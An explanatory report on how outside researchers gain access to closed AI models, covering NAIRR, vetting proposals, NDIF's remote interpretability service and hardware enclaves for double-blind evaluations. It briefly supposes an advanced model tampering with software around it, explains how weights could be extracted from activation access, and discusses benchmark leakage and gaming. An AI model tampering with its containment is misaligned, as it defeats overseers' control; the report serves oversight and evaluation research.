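The result for evaluations may understate the access evaluators need. Researchers who can only sample from a model will publish studies that use only sampling, so a literature review partly reflects the access developers allowed. In the interviews, researchers expected that evaluations of later models might need deeper access, and that they would need more information about a model to explain its behaviour as well as measure it.

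Limited access had also changed what people chose to study. Seven of the 12 interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in larger models. One gave the example of telling a model that x and y stand for certain words and then using x and y in the rest of the conversation. GPT-4 had little trouble with this, but the open models available at the time struggled, and there seemed little point in studying how a model does something it does badly. Open-weight models have improved since 2023, but researchers who want to study an ability that only the newest closed models have would face the same difficulty.

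Studies of a model's internals are the hardest to offer through an interface. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2022 that outsiders could analyse a model's inner workings remotely without getting its weights. A year later, one interviewee said that such work still needed "full code access". Another thought that some experiments could show where in a model something happens without revealing the underlying numbers, while a third expected any such method to reveal a lot about the model's design. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic service, has since built an interface for such experiments.

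Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers themselves build research APIs offering word probabilities, fine-tuning, more information about each model, and access to families of related models. Old versions would stay available after an update. The developer would keep the weights, though a board independent of the developer's own research could decide which projects got access. They also considered a trusted third party, which might only mediate between developers and researchers, or might bring companies and universities together to do safety research. They warned that such a body could break competition law or concentrate power in the leading AI companies.

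They also warned that users of any interface, whoever runs it, can collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model on them, cheaply copying some of the strong model's abilities. Developers therefore have a reason to restrict even sampling, and an intermediary that wants their cooperation has to be careful about who gets access.

### Vetting researchers without holding the model

The proposals of 2024 mostly gave the intermediary a smaller role. That January, Casper and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who has only sampling, the first item on Bucknall and Trager's list, has little means of finding out why a chatbot gives wrong answers. According to *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), Casper and colleagues discussed on-site access for the deepest audits. Auditors would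 visit a secure environment that contained the model, the systems around it and the relevant data. They might need certification and would work under strict confidentiality rules. If the developer provides the secure environment, nobody else has to hold the weights.

OpenMined, an organisation that works on remote audits, had suggested giving neither the auditor nor the intermediary direct access to the model. As in SafeInsights, an auditor would write a test using mock data and the developer would run it on the real system, so the developer would again see the test before running it.

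Longpre and colleagues addressed another obstacle in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help a burglar has to ask it for such help, and the developer may then close her account. As Harrington and Vermeulen describe the proposal, she could register her identity and research plan in advance. If the developer's software flagged her account, staff could compare her activity with the plan. Developers would also promise to restore the accounts of people who had acted in good faith.

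Longpre and colleagues also suggested that several outside organisations should each receive a key to a developer's API. Each organisation could share its key with researchers it trusted and would be responsible if one of them misused it. A university with a key would decide which researchers got access but would hold only the key itself.

The US agency NTIA noted in March 2024 that an API between researchers and developers could protect trade secrets and safety controls, and that somebody had to vet the researchers, but it did not say who. NTIA mentioned in a footnote that GovAI had asked it to support a secure research API inside NAIRR, with deeper access for more trusted users.

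Harrington and Vermeulen, whose work the Mozilla Foundation supported, wanted developers to stop deciding which researchers get access to their models. They examined the research access offered by six companies in 2024. Anthropic gave approved researchers $1,000 of credit but held them to its ordinary usage rules and did not let them fine-tune its models. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process an application and did not reply to applicants it rejected. Google had no such programme. Longpre and colleagues had also found a strong impression among researchers that it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

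They recommended an independent body that would select researchers, distribute subsidised access, and authorise the use of unreleased models and internal documents. Researchers would work through a special API, a query system or a sandbox (a closed-off testing environment). The body would not need the weights for any of this.

In the United States, they thought the National Science Foundation (NSF) might be the best choice, because it already awarded computing time through NAIRR. In the EU, they suggested the European Commission's AI Office could assess applications if it got more staff. In Britain, the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, already had experience testing models and recruiting outside experts. All three would mainly vet researchers, so the British and European versions did not include a public host for model weights either.

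In 2022, Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed an intermediary with even less power, a review board that would read research proposals and recommend some of them to developers. Each developer could still refuse or delay any recommended proposal.

| | Who holds the weights? | What does the intermediary do? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | NAIRR for some models, developers for the rest | Hosts, vets and passes requests on |
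| NAIRR Task Force | Whoever downloads the model | Awards credits and lists shared models |
| Liang and colleagues | Developer | Advises the developer on proposals |
| Bucknall and Trager | Developer | Perhaps vets, with a wider role possible |
| Casper and colleagues, on-site audits | Probably the developer | Perhaps certifies auditors |
| Longpre and colleagues | Developer | Vets researchers and answers for misuse |
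| NTIA | Not specified | Not specified |
| Harrington and Vermeulen | Developer | Vets researchers and authorises access |

A body that vets researchers can stop a developer from choosing its own critics. But the developer still controls the machines and could supply the wrong model. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a research API might offer a slightly different version from the one the public uses, so they advise anyone testing the safety of a public product to test the product itself.

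Social Science One was in a similar position with Facebook's faulty dataset. A host with the weights could be sure that a model had not changed between two experiments, but it would still need to test the public product with the same questions to find out whether the developer had deposited the right model.

### NAIRR from pilot to operations centre

NAIRR started as a pilot in January 2024. NSF ran it with private partners that included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects and involved more than 25 companies and other private partners, according to NSF figures reported in MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Nothing in MeriTalk's account suggests that any partner had deposited the weights of a closed model. A company can join this kind of partnership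 without doing so, by giving researchers credits and keeping its model on its own machines.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September 2025, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run an operations centre, which NSF described as a first step towards a lasting national programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center won, and on 1 September 2026 NSF announced an award of $35 million over five years, according to Mann Bruch (2026). The Texas Advanced Computing Center is its main partner.

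The centre will run NAIRR's online portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply resources. NSF also expects it to integrate "computing, data, models and tools". For models, this could mean putting open-weight models on university machines or linking users to a company's API, so the announcement still doesn't separate the two jobs that the 2022 proposal mixed together.

The centre is unlikely to host models itself, given its budget. According to GrantExec's summary of the call for bids, the award covers management and coordination but not new infrastructure. It is $7 million a year, whereas the Task Force wanted at least $55 million a year for the operating organisation alone, on top of the $2.25 billion for resources.

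NSF also announced a $100 million programme in 2026 for up to ten regional computing hubs, but it will mainly fund their coordination, training and teaching. States, universities, charities and companies are to pool their resources for the machines. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that the agency would be "priced out" of the very highest-end capabilities and wanted to give many researchers access to the next level down. Capabilities at that level could be enough to run many open-weight models, but a public host on such a budget might struggle to run the newest closed model even if its developer offered the weights for free.

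Congress has considered a plan closer to GovAI's. Representatives Obernolte and Beyer introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) that March. The bill would require NAIRR, if Congress provided the money, to offer resources including an API "providing structured access to artificial intelligence models". NAIRR would also have to support the testing and evaluation of AI systems in the United States, and to reserve a significant share of its computing power for projects mainly about matters such as privacy, ethics or safety.

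But the bill would not require any developer to supply a model, and it does not specify an amount of funding. It would allow NAIRR to accept cash, services and property from the private sector, whose representatives would also sit on any advisory committees. A developer could therefore supply a model, help fund the institution that studies it and advise that institution, which would give the developer much the same influence as Marlow Credit had over its university.

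Early in 2026, senators from both parties reintroduced legislation to establish NAIRR formally, but MeriTalk reported in September that NAIRR still lacked permanent status. Meanwhile, NSF is making NAIRR part of its regular research infrastructure. Without a law, a later NSF director or a budget cut could presumably end it more easily.

### Why a developer would agree

Anderljung and colleagues saw from the start that NAIRR might have no models to host. They expected that getting models from developers would probably be its biggest challenge, and that private companies would be the hardest to persuade. They suggested several incentives, but most of these work better on universities and government agencies than on companies.

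Reputation was one reason for companies to give outsiders access. A company's claims about safety are easier to believe when outsiders have checked them, and outsiders may find faults that the company can then fix. Anderljung and colleagues cited the interfaces that Facebook and Twitter had recently opened to researchers as encouraging examples. Both now look like warnings, because Facebook's data on links contained an error and the European Commission later fined Twitter, by then renamed X. A company that opens its systems to win trust can close them again when the researchers become inconvenient.

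NAIRR could also pay developers for access. Researchers can already buy ordinary access to most closed models, so paying for more of it would mainly help those with small grants. An auditor needs things that developers don't normally sell, such as a view of the model's activations or a version that does not refuse requests. The price would have to cover the risk to a company's most valuable secret, and NAIRR has little money to offer. Good cybersecurity, which the host would need anyway, would lower that risk, but it wouldn't give developers a reason to agree.

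Computing power is a stronger incentive for people who lack it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that anyone who trained a model on NAIRR's machines should be expected to share it through the interface. Government agencies might open up their models in return for computing time or data. The leading developers have their own supply, so neither offer would attract them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that NAIRR begin with academics' models to prove that the system worked. This is practical, but academics are already the group most willing to share their models, and NAIRR would still have to persuade the leading developers.

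The remaining option is legal compulsion, which Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2022 only for high-stakes models that the government itself uses. Researchers at Stanford told NTIA that the law should require developers of large models to give researchers access, but with the provider's consent as part of the process. It is unclear how much such a law would add if the provider could still refuse.

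Harrington and Vermeulen went further and proposed a regulator with powers like those in Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, advised by independent experts on the merits of each project. Developers had promised governments that outsiders could test their models before release, but the UK's institute had been unable to get that access from some of them. They argued that an independent academic programme might need the force of law if companies could turn away a government body.

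Under that article, a company can object only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger the company's security or confidential information. The second ground would matter far more for AI models than for most platform data. A developer could argue, perhaps often correctly, that deep access to a model's internals always puts a trade secret at risk. Researchers have also waited a long time for any data under Article 40(4).

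Even a quick and strict law on this pattern would give researchers only a right to use the model, and the developer could keep the weights. To give a host control of the machines, the law would have to require developers to deposit a working copy of each model and replace it when they release a new version. Legislators would then have to decide who pays to run the copy and who is liable if somebody steals it.

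## The National Deep Inference Fabric, 2023 to 2026

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University in Boston, already hosts large AI models for researchers. The free service lets them study and change a model's internals while it runs. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) NDIF holds only models whose weights anyone can download, so its work can show whether a university can run large models for outsiders, but not whether a developer would trust a university with secret weights.

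In 2024 NSF awarded Northeastern $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The team had probably started earlier, since NDIF's website has a 2023 copyright notice. Northeastern writes the software, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois supplies the processors, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

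Arjun Guha, one of the project's leaders, gave two reasons for it in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). Most laboratories cannot afford the hardware that large models need, and ordinary services don't support experiments on a model's internals, which require running the model very differently from a commercial chatbot.

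*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the system, looked for signs of these barriers in 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. It took the papers from the references of a recent survey and noted the largest model in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. The typical newly released model was 2.7 times as large as the typical model under study in 2019–20, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

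The team suspects that hardware and engineering explain part of this gap. The count alone cannot confirm this, because some researchers may prefer small models, which are easier to analyze.

### One experiment, step by step

The paper includes code for activation patching, a standard experiment for finding where a model stores a fact, such as that the Louvre is in Paris. The experiment uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights.

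She gives the model two unfinished sentences, which place the Louvre and the Colosseum "in the city of". At one early layer, she copies the activations for "Colosseum" over those for "Louvre" and lets the model carry on. It now completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome". On NDIF, the experiment would run like this:

1. She writes a short program with NNsight, the team's free extension of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for AI research. When she names the model, NNsight downloads an outline of it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. The outline gives the layout and dimensions of the layers without the weights, so it fits on a laptop.
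2. One line of her program copies the activations, and another marks the model's final output as a value to save. A short setting tells NNsight to use NDIF's machines instead of her own.
3. NNsight does not carry out these lines on her laptop. It records them as an intervention graph, a map of the operations she wants and the places where they connect to the model. She can check it for errors, such as mismatched dimensions, by using dummy data.
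4. Her laptop sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. The server puts it in the queue for Llama 3.1 8B, which is already in memory because other researchers use the same copy.
5. The server runs both sentences through the model and makes her change when it reaches the chosen layer. NDIF splits the largest models across many processors, and each processor receives the whole graph.
6. The server returns only the output she saved. Her experiment leaves the shared weights as they were, so the next researcher starts with the same model.

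The changed answer suggests that the copied activations carried the information about which building the sentence described. One pair of sentences is weak evidence, so she would repeat the test with many pairs and at several layers.

In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' definition of the graph, a model consists of values V and operations A, and an experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′. Connections called getters carry values from the model into the experiment (V to A′), and setters carry results back (V′ to A). In the example, a getter reads the activations for "Colosseum" and a setter writes them in place of those for "Louvre".

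The combined graph must have no loops. She cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because that value depends on what happened at layer 5.

This design lets strangers share a model. Anthropic's internal tool for remote experiments, Garçon, let the company's researchers run any code they liked. One person's code could interfere with another's, so each user needed a separate copy of the model, which is expensive.

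### Speed and queues

For the main speed test, the team ran activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences. They used OPT, a family of open models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion weights, on a machine with four Nvidia H100 processors. They compared running the models directly on the machine with running them through NDIF, and did a similar comparison with Llama 3.1. The times are in seconds:

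| Model | Loading, direct | Loading, NDIF | Experiment, direct | Experiment, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

NDIF saves loading time because the model is already in memory. Running the experiment takes longer through NDIF at every model size, since the request and the result have to cross a network.

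With the largest OPT model, a single experiment takes about 26 seconds directly and 3 seconds through NDIF. But each further experiment takes 0.85 seconds longer through NDIF, so someone who kept the model loaded would spend less time in total from the 28th experiment on. NDIF therefore suits short, occasional jobs and people without four H100s, who include most researchers.

The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each hold part of a model. The two ran at similar speeds in ordinary use, but NDIF was much faster when an experiment changed the model's activations. Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. NDIF changes them where the model runs, and can return just a single number, such as the difference between the model's scores for two answers.

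Users of a shared service also have to queue. The team simulated up to 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B at once, each requesting one layer's activations. Because the server handled one request at a time, the typical wait rose roughly in line with the number of users and became less predictable. The team planned to have the server process several requests together.

These simulated users each sent only the word "hello", repeated up to 24 times, so their requests took little work to process. Training an add-on for a model with 405 billion weights would hold up the queue for much longer, and the test does not show how long other users would wait.

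### What NDIF offers

A researcher can register for a free key and use several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also shows an image generator and gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Users can load other models on demand, including checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different stages of training. Bucknall and Trager had found that researchers need checkpoints to work out what a stage of training changed.

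Anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware, but researchers need a US affiliation or a US collaborator to use the processors in Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF also has a website for running experiments without writing code. NDIF doesn't mention a panel that judges projects or a review of outputs, and it has little need for either, because anyone with enough computing power could download the same model and do the same work without NDIF's permission.

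On its home page, NDIF claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations, without explaining what either figure covers. Researchers may cite NNsight without having used NDIF's machines, so the citations do not measure how much research the service made possible. The number of users, the number of completed jobs and typical waiting times would be more informative. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented their paper in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

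When the grant began, Northeastern University said that researchers would not get direct access to ChatGPT or Gemini because the companies had not opened them to outside research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of closed models "a key limitation". They add that companies could technically support the system while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to build it into their products.

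They did not test this claim on a closed model. Their proposed arrangement also differs from a neutral host, because a developer that built NNsight into its own product would still hold the weights and control access. Garçon shows that remote work on the internals of a company's models is possible, but its users were the company's own researchers.

### What secrecy would change

If a developer deposited a closed model with NDIF and it had 405 billion weights, as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weights would take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the model represented each token with 16,384 numbers at each layer, which is plausible for its size, one token's activations at one layer would take up 32,768 bytes, or about 33 kilobytes.

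A researcher wants to know whether the model processes false statements differently from true ones. She runs 10,000 statements of 200 tokens each through it, two million tokens in all, and saves the activations at one layer. These activations take up 66 gigabytes, 8% of the size of the model's weights. Activations from ten layers would take up 655 gigabytes, or 81%.

The smaller file records how the model handled her statements. It is not a copy of 8% of the model, and nobody could run the model from it. But it contains about 33 billion numbers. Checking one every second would take a reviewer more than a thousand years, and no single number would look wrong the way a small cell in a table does.

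A user can also work out weights from activations, even if the server never returns a weight. Much of a model's computation is multiplying activations by weights and adding the results. For example, a step might take two inputs, *a* and *b*, and compute 3*a* + 5*b*, where the weights 3 and 5 are secret. A user who sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 gets 3, the first weight. Setting *a* to 0 and *b* to 1 gives 5, the second.

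For good scientific reasons, NNsight lets researchers read the inputs and outputs of every model component and overwrite activations with numbers of their choice. In one of the paper's examples, setting three activations to 10 makes the model answer "lie" instead of "truth".

For a step with 16,384 inputs and as many outputs, the trick takes 16,384 attempts and reveals 268 million weights. The results would fill about half a gigabyte, less than 1% of what the researcher with the false statements downloaded. Any download limit low enough to stop the thief would therefore also stop her harmless study. Banning overwriting would not be enough to stop the thief either, because a thief who saw enough ordinary inputs and outputs of the same step could work out the weights by solving simultaneous equations.

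### Three restrictions and their cost

NDIF has researchers work with a copy of a model's weights to protect the shared original from damage. A host for closed models would have to stop researchers from reading even the copy. They could then no longer check for themselves which weights changed when a developer trained a model to refuse requests. They also could not look for a fact in the weights, edit it and see what else changed, unless the host did the editing for them.

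NNsight also lets a researcher train a small add-on to a model and download it. A host might allow the download because the add-on is her own work, but it would need to check that she had not trained the add-on to imitate part of the model. One sample program in the paper comes fairly close to doing that, by training a simple predictor of one layer's output from the previous layer's output.

The host would also have to limit which operations researchers can use. It might let them copy activations from one ordinary sentence to another, as in the Louvre experiment, but not insert their own numbers or save both the input and output of the same step. The intervention graph makes such limits more practical because software can inspect the whole experiment before running it, which would be much harder with free-form code like Garçon's.

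This restriction would most hinder the development of new methods. NNsight's designers wanted researchers to be able to run any experiment they could run on their own machines. An approved list can include only methods already invented and checked, so a researcher with a new idea would have to persuade the host to allow it before she knew whether it worked. The list would also miss some leaks. ICPSR has to watch for pairs of tables that are harmless separately but reveal a small number when one is subtracted from the other, and permitted operations on a model could leak information in combination in the same way.

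Most of the 66 gigabytes could stay on the server if the host returned summaries instead of raw activations. The researcher could train a detector of false statements on the server and receive only the detector's accuracy at each layer, perhaps a hundred numbers, which a person can check. The Louvre experiment would still work, because she wanted only the next word back. NDIF can already calculate results on the server to save time, so part of the software exists.

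Summaries would do more harm to exploratory work. Suppose the detector is right 95% of the time. If the false statements happen to be longer than the true ones, it may have learned only to measure length. She could test this and other explanations as they occurred to her if she had the raw activations, but with summaries she would have to submit a new request for each one and wait for another review.

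She could explore on an open model and send only the finished test to the closed one, much as SafeInsights' users will write their programs with made-up data. NNsight suits this well because the same code works on a laptop and on a remote server. But the open model may not have the behaviour she wants to study, which may be why she needed the closed one.

These restrictions control only what researchers take out. Protecting the stored weights from a break-in is a separate and probably more expensive problem.

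### NDIF's dependence on others

NDIF has good answers to most of the six questions about neutrality. A university computing centre holds the working copies, and NDIF's main web pages describe no right for developers to read papers before publication. The team's paper lists NSF and several charitable programmes as funders, but no AI companies. NDIF says its outside advisory board has 11 members from universities and academic computing centres.

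NDIF lets researchers use a model only if its developer has authorised them, and it relies on Hugging Face to check this. A developer could therefore refuse a critic, although the critic might well find another copy if the model is open.

Much of NDIF's independence comes from hosting open models. Meta gave up most of its control over Llama 3.1 when it released the weights publicly, without negotiating terms with a host. NDIF's record is therefore poor evidence that a host could get equally generous terms for a closed model.

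NDIF's most obvious weakness is its funding, because one agency, NSF, supports both the staff and the Illinois computers. The project's grant ends on 30 April 2028, and NSF had committed $6.19 million of it by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. ICPSR also lost an NSF grant in 2025, but it had many other sponsors. If NDIF's money ran out, another university could set up its own version because the code is free, but it would need to find the processors.

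NDIF also depends on Hugging Face, which supplies both the outline of each model and the permission check. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. By then more than 18 million people were using the site to share over 3 million models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site would stay open to every developer's models and that users would not need Nvidia's processors.

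Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a main distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its promise, because people who run open models need processors. But it also contributes more models to Hugging Face than anyone else, so it would be competing with other contributors on a site it owned. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a subtler worry, that Nvidia could keep every model available but make them run fastest on its own chips. This would hardly affect NDIF, which already uses Nvidia processors, but new conditions on downloads would affect it far more.

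Huang did not say who could enforce the promise. He resigned in mid-November, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, pledged to keep supporting open AI regardless of who led Nvidia, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Huang returned after eleven days, as dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang* (2026) reports. The promise still stands, but Huang could not have kept it while he was away.

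Government limits on open-weight models could harm NDIF more than a change of owner at Hugging Face. Nvidia warned investors that government restrictions might hurt the platform, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. In July, 25 companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly. Because NDIF runs on federal money, it could do little to resist such restrictions.

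NDIF could reduce its reliance on Hugging Face by storing the outlines itself and checking permissions with developers directly. If developers stopped releasing weights, NDIF could probably keep running the models it already has, but within a year or two those models would be too old for research on what the newest systems can do.

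## Hardware enclaves as a substitute for a trusted host, 2024 to 2026

A developer that gave secret weights to a university host such as NDIF would have to trust the university's staff and security. A hardware enclave could remove much of the need for that trust, because even the machine's operator cannot read what the enclave computes.

*TRUCE* (2024) proposes testing language models with private questions. A trusted third party could run the test unencrypted on its own computers, or the test could run inside an enclave instead.

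### Two sets of secrets

Most proposals for outside access protect only the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too. P(M) is the information the model owner wants to keep private, and R(E) is what the evaluator needs from the owner. A privacy problem arises if the two sets overlap. It becomes a mutual privacy problem if P(E), the evaluator's private information, also overlaps with R(M), what the owner needs from the evaluator.

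Suppose researchers want to test Marlow Credit's scoring model with 1,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in postcode. Marlow wants to hide its weights, and the researchers want to hide the applications, because if Marlow saw them first, it could adjust the model to treat those applicants fairly and change nothing for anyone else. Volkswagen did something similar with software in some of its cars that detected the official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself.

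Questions can also leak by accident. If they pass through a developer's servers, they may end up in the training data of its next model and inflate that model's score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models they tested.

Outside evaluators commonly send their questions through an API that the developer runs. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, but evaluators cannot check this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore gave OpenAI's model o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Developers also want to know that an evaluator with special privileges is staying within the agreed limits, but if they watch the evaluator's work, they may see the questions.

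Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. Cryptography could in theory let two parties compute on encrypted data without special hardware, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes this as still several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models. Hardware enclaves are much faster, and Bucknall and colleagues considered them promising but at an early stage.

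Keeping a test secret from a developer limits how much the developer can help. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a developer can help without seeing the test, by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators may still spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, which seems acceptable for a final test but harder to justify while they are still designing it.

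### How an enclave identifies its software

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor, which derives a private signing key from them. The maker also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the processor creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who removed a memory chip would find only scrambled data. The processor destroys this key when the enclave stops.

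Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which take their instructions from a main processor. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support hardware enclaves. Nvidia's system encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU, and the links between GPUs in a machine with several, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Encryption keeps the machine's operator out of the enclave, but it does not stop the program inside from sending an evaluator's questions to the developer. The evaluator therefore also needs attestation. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware and operating system up to the evaluation program. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any character in the file changes. The main processor signs the list of hashes with its private key.

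Bicakci describes three checks that each party makes on this signed report:

1. The signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. The hashes match those of the software that the party has agreed to.
3. The report contains a random number that the party has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

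A hash shows that the software is unchanged, but not what it does. Programmers can read source code, but the computer runs a compiled version that is very hard to read, and compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files. A reproducible build produces an identical file every time, so anyone can compile the published source and compare the resulting file's hash with the one in the report. One honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution. Each party sends its secrets only after these checks pass.

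Two people could use an enclave to find out which of them is richer. Both would read a short program that compares two bank balances, names the owner of the larger one and deletes the figures. Once they had each confirmed that the enclave was running this program, they would send in their balances.

An AI evaluation is harder to arrange, because the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for scoring it may both be secret. OpenMined, the non-profit behind many of these tests, lets each party hide parts of its code. Its software then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

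An approved list stops hidden code from opening a connection, but the agreed result still leaves the enclave. A thief could try to hide information about the weights in that result, much as NDIF's users could work out weights from activations, so someone has to decide how much the result may contain.

### What the parties still have to trust

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. If so, the parties are safer than they would be with a single university administrator who can read everything. But the argument holds only if the chip and the software work as designed.

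If the chip's secret numbers leak, or the maker mishandles its certification keys, an impostor can produce convincing reports. Intel or AMD supplies the lowest layers of software as closed code that outsiders cannot rebuild. Every customer gets the same code, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to attack one of them, but all of them have to trust the maker. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a proposal for auditing private software, acknowledges that attackers may also infer secrets from a processor's timing or power use.

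Ordinary programming mistakes can also defeat an enclave. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed a WhatsApp service that uses enclaves to process private messages with AI. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after computing its hashes, so a malicious employee of Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used such a file to load spying software without changing the hashes.

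Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain advanced models. They suggest that if a model tampered with the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. This seems too hopeful, because the hashes describe the software the enclave loaded at the start. Another program would have to keep checking for later changes.

The connection to the enclave also needs protection. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, found no ready-made code for securing the whole path from a user's laptop to an AI model in an enclave, and had to write its own (*Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025).

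### The 2024 pilot

In 2024 OpenMined tested the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its secret models. The institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD main processor and an Nvidia H100.

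Each organisation kept its asset on its own server, alongside a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the mock versions. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. The real model and questions travelled over encrypted connections to the enclave, which returned the results to the researcher, deleted what remained and shut down.

With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. The participants' own work took the rest, about 96% of the time, even though they had only five harmless questions to agree on.

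Each side also saw more than the other would want to reveal in a real test. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. The team suggested NNsight, the software behind NDIF, as a possible way to hide the architecture. But NNsight normally gives researchers an outline of the model's layers, so it would need changes first.

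The pilot showed that the procedure works, but neither organisation had to risk anything secret, and Beers and Toner say that the largest models would need significant engineering work. This is not enough to support their conclusion that developers "can no longer use privacy, security, and IP as conclusive excuses" for refusing access.

### Google's model and secret prompts

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real secrets. It ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, on private prompts from MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, conducted the evaluation. Google called the arrangement "double-blind" because neither side could see the other's secret.

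The prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives harmful answers about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. It has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* For this test, AVERI selected prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

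1. The developer and evaluator agree to work together. One prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the other prepares the prompts and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or prompts.
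5. Each uploads its secrets and its code, blacking out parts of the code if necessary.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves the evaluation.
7. The enclave runs the evaluation and sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen. It then shuts down.

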